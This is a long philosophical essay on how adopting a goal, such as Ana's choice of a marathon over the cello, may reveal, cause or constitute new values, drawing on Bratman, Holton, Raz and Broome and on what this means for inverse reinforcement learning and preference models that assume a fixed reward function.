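# When adopting a goal changes what a person values, and what value learners should infer

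## What a goal is, and what a value learner assumes

A person adopts a goal when they go from finding an outcome attractive to being set on bringing it about. Afterwards, they often care about things they did not care about before. Philosophers of action have long asked what adopting a goal does to a person's values. The question now also matters in practice, because engineers build systems that infer what people value from what they do.

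Suppose that in January Ana would like to learn the cello and to run a marathon. She finds the two equally attractive, has time for only one, and picks the marathon. A month later she cares about her split times (how long she takes to run each kilometre), which meant nothing to her in January, and a slow final kilometre can spoil her morning.

### Six words for Ana's state of mind

Ana's case distinguishes several states that ordinary speech blurs together. Desire, a pull towards something, is the loosest of them, and Ana has two desires in January. Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, studied how people tell a desire from an intention in somebody else. They argue that a person can desire anything but can intend only their own actions. Ana can want dry weather on race day, for example, but she cannot intend it. When 109 students filled the gap in a sentence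 where a speaker insists on someone else being back by midnight, 94 per cent chose "want" or "hope". When the sentence was about the speaker's own return, 82 per cent chose "intend" or "plan".

Desires and intentions also differ in their place in reasoning, since desires mostly go into deliberation and intentions come out of it. In a second experiment, 206 undergraduates read that a man called Carl wanted to look generous to his relatives, and chose the verb that followed "so he" in a sentence about a large donation to charity. Here 97 per cent picked a verb of intention, compared with only 43 per cent when Carl still knew little about charities. These findings concern the concepts people apply to one another, and Malle and Knobe set aside what the states really are. The findings still offer a usable way to distinguish Ana's two desires, which went into her thinking in January, from the intention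 to run that came out of it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective evaluation of one thing relative to another. In that sense, Ana has no preference between the cello and the marathon in January. The same entry points out that whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks may depend on whether they mean to make a fire, a shelter or a sculpture. Ana's new preference for even splits over ragged ones similarly depends on her goal of running the marathon, and would be hard to make sense of without it.

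Values are what a person cares about, and they are broader and last longer than goals. Ana's underlying values are what she cared about before she picked her goal, including whatever led her to pick it. Suppose these were her health and a taste for getting better at difficult things. That taste could equally have led her to take up the cello. An adopted value is the worth an outcome has for a person only because she has taken on a goal. The dispute is over whether Ana's concern with her splits is an adopted value.

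Psychologists use "goal" broadly. Noba's *Motives and Goals*, a chapter in an open psychology textbook, defines it as the cognitive representation of a desired state. By that definition, playing the cello would also be a goal of Ana's, since she can picture herself doing it and likes the idea. In a narrower sense that fits this case better, a goal is a represented future outcome that a person has selected and that guides what she does over time. Ana's only goal in this sense is the marathon.

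An intention is the state of being settled on doing something. It resists reconsideration and guides further planning, and the philosopher Michael Bratman built his theory of intention on those two features. Ana has her intention from the evening she picks, before she owns running shoes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* (2009) gives the similar case of someone who intends to write a book review but hasn't opened the book. It adds that intention "is not merely predominant desire". Ana's case makes that plausible, because her desires were tied and so her intention could not have been the strongest of them.

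That leaves commitment. Alonso (2024), in *A Hybrid View of Commitment*, observes that the word covers both faithfulness to a promise and determination to stick to a goal. Only the second sense matters for Ana, whose commitment is her continuing attachment to the goal of running the marathon after she has adopted it. It shows when she goes out for a run on a wet Tuesday in the fourth week, even though nothing about running appeals to her then.

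### Three readings of the change

There are three accounts of what happened to Ana between January and February. They are easiest to tell apart by what each implies about Ana when she picked the cello.

On the revealing reading, adopting the goal showed values that Ana already had. Perhaps she had leaned towards running all along without noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes gaps in a person's preferences that can be filled in only one way, because the person already has a complete ranking that introspection or observation would reveal. If Ana's tie was a gap like that, picking the cello would have been a mistake by her own standards, and she would probably have felt some wistfulness whenever she saw runners. Or perhaps she already had a more general liking for progress she can measure. She would then have come to care about metronome markings if she had picked the cello,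 and someone who interviewed her well enough in January could have predicted both outcomes.

Economics has a more radical version of the revealing reading. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. On that definition, Ana's picking the marathon is the same thing as her preferring it, whatever she said about a tie. Most economists have not gone that far, but they still infer preferences from choices, which matters a good deal below.

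The causal reading holds that adopting the goal caused Ana to gain new values. She trained for a month, made friends who run, and watched her times fall, and as a result she began to care about her split times. If she had picked the cello instead, she would now care about intonation and not about split times. Her values in January need not have determined which of these concerns she developed. Because cause and effect are separate, the new values might take weeks to develop, or never develop. They might also outlast the goal, so Ana could drop the marathon in March and still care about her splits for years. A friend whom Ana persuaded to come to every session might develop the same concern without adopting any goal.

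On the constitutive reading, the link is tighter because having the goal is part of what it is to have the value. If Ana said she was set on the marathon but did not care at all whether her preparation was on course, we would doubt that she had adopted the goal. Here too, she would have had a different value if she had chosen the cello, but she would have gained that value in adopting the goal and would lose it when she gave the goal up.

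In *Commitment, Reasons, and the Will*, the philosopher Ruth Chang defends a view of this kind about romantic love. On the usual model, a commitment works like a promise, where a norm that promises give reasons already exists and making a promise triggers it. Chang denies that this model can explain the special reasons people have in committed relationships, and holds that those reasons rest on the inner commitment itself. Applying this view to marathons requires a further step, and so does moving from having a reason to care about something to actually caring about it. A person might accept Chang's claim about reasons and still take the causal reading of Ana's feelings.

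Asking about the cello therefore separates the revealing reading from the others, but it does little to separate the causal reading from the constitutive one, because on both readings the cellist has a concern that the runner lacks. Timing and what happens when Ana quits are better tests of that difference.

One complication affects all of this. Split times carry information. Anybody who wants to finish a marathon has a use for a number that indicates whether she is on course, and needs no new value to take an interest in it, only a new means to something she wanted already. The more telling question is about the marathon itself. In January, finishing it tied with playing the cello. Suppose both were now equally far off and equally costly to reach. If Ana would no longer be indifferent, something has changed besides her information. (It is also possible that each reading is right about some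 part of the change. People are untidy.)

### How a machine infers what someone values

A value learner is a system that infers what people value from their behaviour or judgements, in order to act on it. People build value learners because nobody knows how to write those values down. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In chess, the reward is easy to state as one point for a win and minus one for a loss. But reinforcement learning offers no guidance on what reward would train a robot to scramble an egg, as Rawat and Rust (2026) recall in their survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A value learner is supposed to work out the reward by watching people.

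What it looks for is a reward function, a rule that gives each state or action a number for how good it is. The modelled person is assumed to pursue high numbers. She does not have to pursue them perfectly. The usual model of imperfect pursuit, known as Boltzmann rationality, is

P(a) ∝ exp(βU(a))

where P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, U(a) is how much value she can expect from it, and the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get actual probabilities one computes exp(βU(a)) for every option and divides each result by their sum. The number β sets how closely choice follows value. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe it as a dial between completely random choice, at zero, and choice that is always optimal, at infinity.

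Suppose a run by the river is worth one unit more to Ana than a run over the hill. She takes the river path on 50 per cent of mornings when β is 0, 73 per cent when β is 1, and 95 per cent when β is 3. Doubling all the values and halving β leaves these probabilities unchanged, so her choices alone cannot show whether she has a strong preference that she follows loosely or a weak one that she follows closely.

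Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the calculation and infers values from choices. Suppose Ana takes the river path on nine mornings out of ten, and a learner compares two reward functions. The first values the paths equally, which gives her particular sequence of choices a probability of about 0.001. The second values the river path one unit more, which gives the sequence a probability of about 0.016 when β is 1. The evidence therefore favours the second function by roughly sixteen to one, and a learner that started with equal probabilities for the two would end up assigning about 94 per cent to the second. Real systems search through far more candidates, but they infer reward from behaviour in the same way.

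The method goes back to *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), in which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They hoped it would help to explain how people and animals learn, and to build machines that pick up skills from demonstrations. They also saw the main difficulty, which is that many reward functions fit any given behaviour. For example, a function that gives zero to everything makes whatever a person does optimal. Later versions assume that people choose noisily rather than perfectly. Rawat and Rust report a large-scale application to Google Maps that learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

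Watching is not the only way to learn. One can also ask people which of two things they prefer and fit a preference model to the answers. The standard one, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, is

P(x preferred to y) = σ(r(x) − r(y))

Here r(x) and r(y) are the scores of the two options, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the person is equally likely to choose either option. If one score is higher by one unit, the person chooses that option with a probability of 73 per cent, as in the river path example, because with two options and β = 1 the noisy-choice formula reduces to this one. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them.

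Chatbot training relies heavily on this formula. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns scores that fit their comparisons, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this method, including that preferences are never circular and that a single number captures them, and concedes that these assumptions often fail in practice. People can use the formula without believing it is literally true. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it "deliberately minimal" and a local approximation to a more complex process.

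### One reward function, fixed in advance

Both methods assume that there is one reward function, that it exists before the behaviour, and that the behaviour does not change it. In the river calculation, the learner multiplied ten probabilities together, all based on the same reward function. The Bradley–Terry model likewise gives "finish a marathon" one score, regardless of when Ana was asked. Even *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which has the human and the robot work together, starts from a reward function that the human already has and the robot does not yet know.

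Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) write in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that existing techniques model human preferences with "a single, static reward function". They think this assumption is unrealistic because preferences change over time and AI systems can change them. The simplification is often harmless, though. Ana's taste in running paths probably holds steady for ten mornings, which is all the learner needs.

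This assumption was challenged early, in a discussion of a more ambitious project. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong, considers learning a utility function (much the same thing as a reward function) that captures what humans care about, so that a machine could pursue it better than they do. A reader objected that people with different life experiences end up with different values, so there may be no complete and consistent function to find. The author replied that one could start from the person as she is now and count her past as part of her, but granted that the whole framework is in trouble if different experiences really do lead to different values. Starting from the present would not help much with Ana in January. Her past is settled, but she is still undecided, and she is about to choose the experience that will shape her values.

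A defender of the fixed function could reply that the essay allows utility to depend on history, so a single function for Ana could give split times some worth if she has adopted the marathon and none if she has not. That function would stay the same when she picks a goal. This works as a formal description, but the function must now contain an entry for every goal she might adopt, and watching her run for a month gives the learner no information about the entries for the cello. Using a single function also leaves open which evaluations should count. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about their own models when they note that including a person's changing state of mind in the description of the world does not settle whether a machine should act on the person's earlier or later evaluations.

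What the learner should infer depends on which reading is right. If adoption only reveals existing values, Ana's February runs are evidence about what she cared about in January, and the standard assumption holds in her case. If adoption causes new values, she had one set of values before she picked the goal and another after. If adoption is partly what constitutes her values, the worth of a fast kilometre depends on a goal that she could still give up. What does adopting a goal do to a person's values, and what should a learner that sees only the runs conclude about them?

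## How an intention settles what to do

When Ana chose the marathon over the cello, her thinking changed, even though she was no fitter and had learned nothing new about running or the cello. She began to wonder where to buy shoes, and she stopped reading advertisements for cello teachers. The best-known account of this change is the planning theory of intention, which Bratman (1987) set out in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*.

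### Deciding before one has to

Instead of settling on one, Ana could have compared running with playing each morning and done whichever appealed more. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives two reasons why people seldom live like that. Thinking takes time, and people often have little of it when they need to act, so they do some of their thinking beforehand. They also need to coordinate their actions with other people's and with their own on other days. For example, Ana's brother needs to be able to count on her turning up if he is to book a hotel for the race weekend in October.

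In January, Ana has only the beginning of a plan. She cannot foresee most of what will happen by October, so a detailed timetable would mostly be wasted effort. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes a woman who decides to pick up a book at a bookshop but leaves the means, such as which route to take and which credit card to use, to work out later.

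An unfinished plan of this kind shapes the thinking that completes it. Bratman's example is a flight home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. Because he intends to catch it, he has to work out how to get from his hotel to the airport. He could take an afternoon limousine, but he plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out without weighing its merits. He can still take a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he compares speed and convenience with cost only for these two options. His intentions determined which question he had to answer and which options were eligible, and he chose among those options based on his ordinary desires.

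The intention also normally controls what a person does when the time comes. If he plans to take a cab at six and sees that it is six, he looks for a cab. A desire for a cab would have been one of several influences on what he did.

### Three norms for plans

Bratman thinks that plans can serve this purpose only if people hold them to certain standards. One standard is consistency, which means that a person should be able to carry out all her plans together if her beliefs are true. Someone who plans to spend all her cash at lunch and then to buy a book with cash has inconsistent plans. Her plans would be consistent if she left open how to pay for the book, because she could use a card. Desires don't have to be consistent in this way. Ana can want to spend Sunday morning running and also want to spend it in bed, but she cannot sensibly plan to do both.

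Another standard is means-end coherence, which requires a person to fill in her plan by the time the details matter. Suppose entries for the marathon close on 1 March. In January, Ana can intend to run without having thought about the entry form. But if on 1 March she still intends to run and knows she has to enter that day, but doesn't intend to enter, her plans are incoherent. She can fix this by entering or by giving up the marathon, and coherence alone doesn't favour either option.

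Stability is the standard that most distinguishes Bratman's theory from its rivals. Suppose someone has decided to go to the theatre rather than to a piano concert, and finds at the door that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he can afford them. Should he reconsider? The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an "interim report" on what seems desirable given what one knows so far. On that view, an intention no longer constrains people once what they know has changed.

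Bratman replies that reconsidering takes time and effort. The theatregoer may already have arranged his evening around the play, and he would have to work out again how his plans fit together. He might still choose the play, or he might switch to the concert but gain too little to justify the effort. In either case he does better to buy the theatre ticket without reconsidering, even if a stranger with the same tastes and no plans would reasonably choose the concert.

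He cannot work this out every time, since deciding whether to deliberate is itself deliberation. People rely on habits instead, and Bratman evaluates a habit by how well it serves a person's rational desires in the long run. If the habit is good, it is reasonable to act on it at the theatre door. This view is open to an objection that J. J. C. Smart made against rule-based moral theories. Someone who follows a rule for its good results, and still follows it when she can see that breaking it would have better results, is guilty of "superstitious rule-worship". Bratman concedes the point and leaves to habit only the cases where it isn't obvious that reconsidering would be worth the trouble. When this is obvious to a person, she ought to reconsider, unless she has special grounds to distrust her own judgement.

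Philosophers still dispute what justifies these norms. According to Millgram's review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* (2018), Bratman came to think that people's limited time and attention were not enough to justify them, and added that people care about governing their own lives and do so partly by planning. Millgram doubts that they care very much. He points to people who have children, or who take jobs that expose them to an employer's whims.

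### A donkey between two haystacks

A simpler theory would not treat intentions as a separate kind of state. *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?* (Mintoff, 2002) cites one by Robert Audi, in which a person intends to do something when she believes she is likely to do it and wants to do it more than anything else she could do.

This theory has trouble explaining how people choose between equally strong desires. In the philosophical story of Buridan's ass, a donkey stands midway between two equally good haystacks and starves because it desires neither more than the other. People can choose in such cases, as Ana did when she formed her intention while her two desires were still equally strong.

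Defenders of Audi's view could answer that choosing the marathon broke the tie by making Ana want it more. That may well happen, but then her decision explains the stronger desire, so it cannot have consisted in following a desire that was already stronger. They could instead say that a passing fluctuation made her desire for the marathon stronger that evening. But then an opposite fluctuation on Thursday should make her switch to the cello. Her intention survives such changes, which a mere surplus of desire would not. A determined reductionist could describe a complex of beliefs and desires that resists reconsideration, excludes rival options and prompts thought about means. Mintoff notes that the two camps need not disagree about whether intentions play these roles, and much of the remaining dispute is then about what to call the thing that plays them.

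Ties are an extreme case of a common situation, in which people choose without having judged any option best. The philosopher Richard Holton argues that this often happens because they are indifferent, cannot compare the options, or have no time to work out which is best. In *The Act of Choice* (2006), he adds that the judgement about which option is best often follows the choice. If so, Ana might sincerely say in February that the marathon was always the better idea, even though she did not think so in January.

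### Resolutions and temptation

At the theatre door, the facts differed from what the theatregoer had expected. Temptation is harder to deal with, because it changes what a person wants and sometimes what she thinks best. Holton (2003), in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, considers a smoker who would rather give up soon than carry on. But whenever she has a cigarette in front of her, she would rather smoke it than not. The two preferences do not conflict, since she can always smoke this one and still give up soon. But if she acts on her strongest desire each time, she will never stop.

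She needs a resolution, which Holton defines as an intention meant, among other things, to defeat the contrary inclinations she expects to have. She resolves to stop smoking on Monday. The date may be arbitrary, but on Monday morning she can't smoke a cigarette without breaking her resolution. In his later book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton treats a resolution as two intentions, one to stop smoking and another not to let temptation deflect the first.

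If the smoker had resolved to quit a week later, it would have been reasonable to enjoy Monday's cigarette, so her resolution seems to have created a reason out of nothing (the bootstrapping objection). Holton answers by distinguishing reconsidering a resolution from revising it. The resolution gives her a reason not to reopen the question when the craving comes. If she does reopen it, her earlier resolution is only one consideration among many and may be outweighed. Holton imagines a god who punishes people for every correct long division. People could train themselves to get the answers wrong, which would be irrational, or they could avoid doing long division. The smoker is like the people who avoid it. She never starts weighing whether to smoke, so she does not reason perversely about it.

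This seems to encourage stubbornness, a worry Holton raises himself. Someone resolves, out of curiosity, to go two days without water. After one day his thirst is far worse than he imagined. He made the resolution to defeat exactly this inclination, but Holton accepts that persisting would be foolish. For him, strength of will is the *reasonable* maintenance of a resolution, and the reason against reconsidering gives way when the resolution was trivial and the contrary desire is strong and justified. He is surely right, but applying his view requires judging which desires are justified, which is hard for someone who refuses to reconsider. Bruxvoort (2023) observes in *Resolution and Resolve* that athletes who follow a training plan obsessively are likely to end up injured or burnt out. Ana's reluctance to go out on a wet Tuesday may be laziness or the first sign of a damaged tendon, and the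 two can feel much alike.

Others doubt that resolutions work at all. Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, argues that whatever tempts a person to abandon an intention will equally tempt her to abandon a second intention meant to protect it. Liberman would replace the second intention with a desire not to reconsider. Bruxvoort replies that temptation can swamp that desire too. Holton's best defence is probably his view that not reconsidering is mostly a matter of ingrained habit, because a habit can operate before the person begins to compare reasons, while a second intention she consults in the moment comes too late.

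A case invented by Gregory Kavka shows more exactly where persistence becomes stubbornness. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin will make you ill but do no lasting harm. You receive the money in the morning and keep it whether or not you then drink. Edward McClennen holds that a rational person would form the intention and then drink, because a policy of sticking to such plans wins the million. Bratman disagrees, because by the afternoon drinking would obviously bring nothing but illness, and he thinks obvious cases call for reconsideration. Holton thinks that anyone who reconsiders should refuse to drink, but is less sure whether one ought to reconsider.

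Ginet, reviewing *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, proposes an explanation for why the smoker's resolution seems sensible and the drinker's does not. On Sunday the smoker foresees that she may change her mind on Monday and regards that change as a mistake, whereas at midnight the drinker foresees a change of mind that he already regards as correct. This difference also explains the case of the man without water, if we suppose he would have agreed beforehand that a terrible thirst was a good reason to stop.

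### When to drop a goal

Bratman and Holton describe good habits of reconsideration without stating exact rules. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, translated much of Bratman's theory into logic, and to do so they had to specify when an agent may drop a goal. Their central notion is the persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal that p if she believes that p is not yet true, has chosen to pursue its becoming true, and will not drop it until certain beliefs are in place. Leaving out the temporal notation, the condition is

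drop p only if B(p) or B(never p) or B(not q)

where B(…) means that the agent believes what is in the brackets, and q is the reason for which she has the goal. An intention is then a persistent goal of performing an action. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, describe an agent limited to the first two grounds as "fanatically committed". An agent who may also use the third has a relativized commitment.

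Let p be Ana's finishing the October marathon, and suppose she adopted this goal so that she could run with her brother, which makes his taking part her reason, q. When she crosses the line she believes p, and the goal lapses. The rule depends on what she believes, so if she mistook a sponsor's arch at 40 kilometres for the finish, she would stop there. If the organisers cancel the race in August and she hears about it, she believes that p will never be true and can stop training. If her brother withdraws in June, the two kinds of agent may act differently. A fanatical Ana keeps training alone, because the race is still possible and she has not finished it, while an Ana with a relativized commitment may stop.

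Suppose that nothing happens to the race or to her brother, but in June a cellist offers Ana free lessons, which she would enjoy more than running. Neither version of the rule lets her drop the marathon, because a better option is not one of the listed grounds. Bratman would be more lenient if the advantage were obvious. We could get his result by adding to q, Ana's reason for running, the condition that nothing better has turned up. But then almost any good offer would release her, and her commitment would be worth little more than Davidson's interim report.

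The formalism also separates what an agent intends from what she merely expects. Ana expects her training to wear out her shoes. If she learned that they would last, she would not try to ruin them, so wearing them out was never one of her persistent goals.

Programmers use these ideas in belief-desire-intention software, which keeps separate records of what a program takes to be true, what it would like to achieve and what it is committed to doing. Bratman and two co-authors sketched an early design in 1988, in which a filter discards options that clash with existing plans and an override lets through those important enough to justify reopening a plan. The program deliberates endlessly if the override is too sensitive, and sticks to its plan as the situation changes if the override is not sensitive enough.

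Bratman suspects that strict persistence may suit a machine better than a person. An engineer can install whichever policy performs best over the long run, even one that makes no exception for obvious cases. Smart's objection doesn't apply to the engineer, who, unlike the person at the theatre door, doesn't have to justify both the policy and the particular act.

### Can we do without norms for intentions?

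Some philosophers accept that people plan but deny that planning needs its own principles. Sergio Tenenbaum agrees with Bratman that older theories of rationality were inadequate, but he thinks the fault was their narrow conception of action. They pictured a person choosing one momentary act after another, whereas much of what people do takes months. Once Ana has begun training for a marathon, she is training for it even while she sleeps or sits at the dentist's. The ordinary requirement to take the means to what one is doing therefore still applies on the wet Tuesday, so Tenenbaum sees no need for a separate norm of stability.

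If Ana switches to the cello in the first week, before she has spent any money or told anybody, it is hard to see what she has done wrong, since she liked the two equally. But if she switches every week, by October she can neither run 42 kilometres nor play a scale. Tenenbaum can explain the difference, because if Ana keeps switching, she never takes sufficient means to either goal. Bratman can explain it too, because switching every week shows a habit of reconsidering that serves her badly, and a single early switch doesn't. The example therefore doesn't refute Bratman, but it suggests that stability matters because it helps people finish things, not for its own sake.

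Luca Ferrero's *Making Up One's Self* (2002) presents a more radical challenge, arguing that a decision has no power over later conduct. Ana's decision does not physically restrain her or give her a new reason, and it settles what she does on the Tuesday only if she makes it again that day. Ferrero thinks she can still coordinate her life, because if she trusts herself to remain rational, she can predict what she will decide. He also allows that, when time is short, Ana need not repeat the whole argument on her doorstep. She can simply endorse her earlier assessment and act on it.

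With that concession, Ana behaves much the same on most days under Ferrero's theory as under Bratman's. The difference is greater when her original options were tied. In January she judged the marathon and the cello equally good, so endorsing that judgment gives her no grounds for going running, and she cannot predict which she would pick if she chose again. Ferrero's answer to uncertainty about the future is to make arrangements that will give one good grounds when the time comes. Ana can pay the entry fee and promise her brother that she will run, but these arrangements work by changing her circumstances. On Bratman's theory she does not need them, because she can carry on with a plan that she has had no cause to reconsider.

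### What a plan leaves open about values

The planning theory can explain much of Ana's behaviour in February without any change in what she values. She studies her split times because she has to work out how to carry out her plan, and she ignores the cello because the filter excludes it. This fits Bratman's view of reasons, which assumes that practical rationality is ultimately a matter of satisfying rational desires. He calls the reasons that come from intentions "framework reasons". They help determine which options a person considers, but their force comes from the benefits of planning in general, so on this account an intention to run does not make running more worthwhile.

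This makes Ana's choices harder to interpret. Suppose that in February somebody offers her the cello on terms just as good as the marathon's, and she goes for her run. She may have come to care more about the marathon, or she may value the two just as she did in January and have declined to reopen the question. Even if she did reopen it, she might keep running because her brother has booked the hotel. The theory is therefore compatible with the revealing, causal and constitutive readings. Means-end coherence does not favour the constitutive reading either. It requires anyone set on a marathon to attend to whether she is on course, but she can do that without valuing her progress for itself.

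Philosophers disagree about whether adopting a goal also makes it more worth pursuing. Some of the critics Millgram discusses hold that only a thing's value matters, regardless of whether a person has made it their end. But Sun (2023) argues in *The Normative Power of Resolutions* that resolving to do something gives a person an additional reason to do it.

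## Whether adopting a goal gives a person new reasons

Sun's claim about resolutions matters for the constitutive reading. If deciding to run the marathon is enough to give Ana a reason to train, her decision created a reason that did not exist before. If it is not enough, a defender of the constitutive reading can still say that Ana cares about training because she has the goal, but her caring may be unjustified.

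In this debate, a reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. It may differ from what moves a person to act. Someone who mistakes a glass of poison for wine is moved to drink it, but on the usual view she has a strong reason not to.

Philosophers on all sides accept that adopting a goal can change a person's reasons indirectly. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, imagines choosing between two equally good films. Once he has bought a ticket for one, he has a better reason to see that one. Ana's entry fee and her brother's hotel booking give her reasons in the same way. Philosophers disagree about whether she already has a new reason on the evening in January when she has decided but has not yet paid for anything or told anybody.

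### The bootstrapping objection

On the standard view, Ana's decision alone gives her no reason to run. The main argument for this view is the bootstrapping objection, named after the impossible feat of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps:

1. If an intention to do something were a reason to do it, a person could give herself a reason that she previously lacked just by forming the intention.
2. Nobody can give herself a reason in that way.
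3. So an intention to do something is never a reason to do it.

Philosophers usually support the second premise with cases. In Bratman's best-known case, a weak-willed person steadily judges one end better than another but adopts the one she judges worse. Suppose Ana thinks she should rest a sore tendon on Saturday, but decides out of vanity to enter a local race. If her reasons for resting weigh 10 and her reasons for racing weigh 9, an intention that added 2 to the case for racing would make racing what she has most reason to do. Yet Ana herself thinks the decision was a bad one, so it would be odd for her to count it as another reason to race.

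*The Bootstrapping Objection* (Piller, 2013) quotes a case from the philosopher John Broome that involves no weakness of will. You are deciding whether to visit Paris, and your reasons weigh slightly against it, but you make a mistake in weighing them and decide to go. Soon afterwards, before you have invested anything in the trip, you discover the mistake. Broome thinks that you should simply change your mind. But if your intention were a reason to go, and the original balance were close enough, then you ought to go to Paris because of your own mistake.

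### Coherence without reasons

The standard view has trouble explaining what is wrong with failing to follow through on a goal. Raz imagines a woman who has resolved to buy a car. She knows she can't buy it without making an offer, yet she cheerfully says she never intends to make one. Something has gone wrong, whether or not buying the car is a good idea, but it is hard to say what if her resolution gives her no reason to make an offer.

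Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, answers that her fault lies in the combination of her attitudes. She breaks the norm of means-end coherence, which Broome states, slightly simplified, as

Rationality requires (if you intend E and believe M is necessary for E, you intend M)

where E is an end and M is a means to it. The brackets matter, because the requirement applies to everything inside them, so giving up the car would satisfy it too. Compare a different rule:

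If you intend E and believe M is necessary for E, rationality requires (you intend M)

This rule would require her to decide on an offer as long as she intended to buy the car, however foolish the purchase. Broome denies that this rule follows from the one above. An inference of the same form fails for necessity. It is necessarily true that if Tom is a bachelor, he is unmarried, but it doesn't follow that if Tom is a bachelor, he is necessarily unmarried, since he could have married.

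Broome's exact formula also makes an exception for means that will come about anyway. If the Queen intends to catch a plane at ten, she must be awake at six. But she need not intend to be awake at six if she already plans to get up at five for another reason.

Broome used to write as though we have a reason to be coherent in this sense, but he came to regard the question as open. He insists only that a reason to be coherent would not automatically be a reason to take the means.

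Raz disputes even that. He thinks that if the woman has a reason either to drop her plan or to make an offer, she has a reason to do each, because doing either would satisfy the original reason. Broome replies that you have a good reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon, and you could do so by eating the lunch in front of you or by killing yourself, but surely you have no reason at all to kill yourself. Raz (2005) answers in *Instrumental Rationality* that you may have such a reason, but one so weak that nobody would normally mention it. He suggests that this is easier to believe if your only reason to stay alive is that a flower needs watering this evening.

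Raz's reply is consistent, but it commits him to saying that people have some slight reason to do many dreadful things. Broome's position seems easier to accept. Raz avoids the unwelcome result about the car by denying that people have a reason to be coherent as such. In his view, the woman's ability to respond to reasons is working badly, much as someone's hearing might. Hearing is valuable even though hearing a particular noise may be worth nothing, and similarly, a murderer's rationality in carrying out the murder has no value.

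The two positions have much the same implication for Ana, because neither philosopher thinks the mere fact that she has decided is a reason to enter the race.

### What Raz allows goals to do

If the decision doesn't give Ana a reason to train, something else must. Raz thinks whatever justifies having a goal also justifies pursuing the means to it. A sick person should take her medicine because the illness threatens her health, and the fact that recovery is her goal adds nothing to that reason. People can have such reasons without having the goal. Raz describes a mother, Annabel, who cares only about her career but still has a reason to buy food for her two-year-old, even though feeding him is not one of her goals.

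He also asks how an intention could be a reason by itself. The fact that a tree leans north gives him no reason to go north, and his intention to go north is just another fact about the world. It makes him more likely to go, but doesn't show that he should.

Facts can still provide reasons when some general consideration makes them relevant, as when driving a car gives a person duties to others on the road. So Raz rejects only the claim that goals and intentions always provide reasons. He holds that a decision reached after deliberation gives a person a reason not to reopen the question. He also thinks having a goal can affect how much reason a person has to do particular things.

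One of Raz's examples is close to Ana's case. Someone is intent on running a marathon every day in August. On the 20th, running that day's marathon is crucial to this ambition, whereas for Raz it would only be a chance to find out what running a marathon feels like. Similarly, buying collectable stamps is usually pointless for anyone who doesn't collect them. Raz's explanation is that many reasons are conditional on pursuing a certain goal. Adopting the goal makes them apply, or makes them stronger, provided that the goal is worth pursuing.

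This is a large concession from an opponent of bootstrapping. Suppose Ana and an equally fit neighbour who has never thought of racing are both considering a 30-kilometre run on Sunday. Each has some reason to go, such as fresh air, but on Raz's view Ana has more reason because the run is part of a worthwhile project of hers. He can say this without holding that she created a reason out of nothing, because the conditional reason existed in January, along with a similar one about practising the cello. Since the project must be worthwhile, a goal of poisoning the neighbour would have given her no reason to buy poison.

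Part of the difference between the two women, however, is in what they will probably do next. Ana's run will probably be one of a series that ends in a marathon, and the neighbour's probably won't. An observer could therefore call Ana's run more useful without thinking that her goal matters beyond making her likely to continue. Raz clearly thinks it does, because people choosing between equally attractive activities treat their goals as adding to their reasons. But he says little about why a goal should have this effect when Ana could just as reasonably not have adopted it.

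### Two attacks on the objection

Smith (2015), in *One dogma of philosophy of action*, complains that philosophers repeat the bootstrapping objection uncritically. His main criticism is that the evidence for its second premise comes from defective intentions. Bratman's case involves weakness of will, and Broome's involves a mistake. These intentions may fail to give reasons because they are defective, so sound intentions may still give reasons.

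Some philosophers appeal instead to evil intentions, arguing that a plan to commit genocide is surely no reason to commit it. Smith gives the same reply and adds that people often have reasons to act wrongly. For example, someone who is obliged to rush a gunman has an excellent reason to run away, which is partly why we admire her if she doesn't.

Smith also argues that a person who believes intentions give reasons can agree that you should change your mind in the Paris case. When you discover your mistake, you acquire a stronger reason to reopen the question, and to reopen it you have to give up the intention, along with any reason it provided. Smith thinks this holds even when a badly made decision happens to be right. He imagines drunkenly deciding to go to France to befriend Serge Gainsbourg, not knowing that flights are cheap and all his friends are there. He thinks he should still drop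 the plan and think again when sober.

Smith is most persuasive about ties. If your reasons for and against going somewhere are perfectly balanced and you decide to go after reasonable thought, he finds it natural to say that you ought to go because you decided to. He admits that this is only an intuition, but thinks his opponents have nothing better. He also denies that mental states are too insubstantial to create reasons. Loving someone gives you a reason to treat her differently from other people, even if someone else would be a better candidate for your love. Likewise, valuing counting blades of grass gives you some reason to count them.

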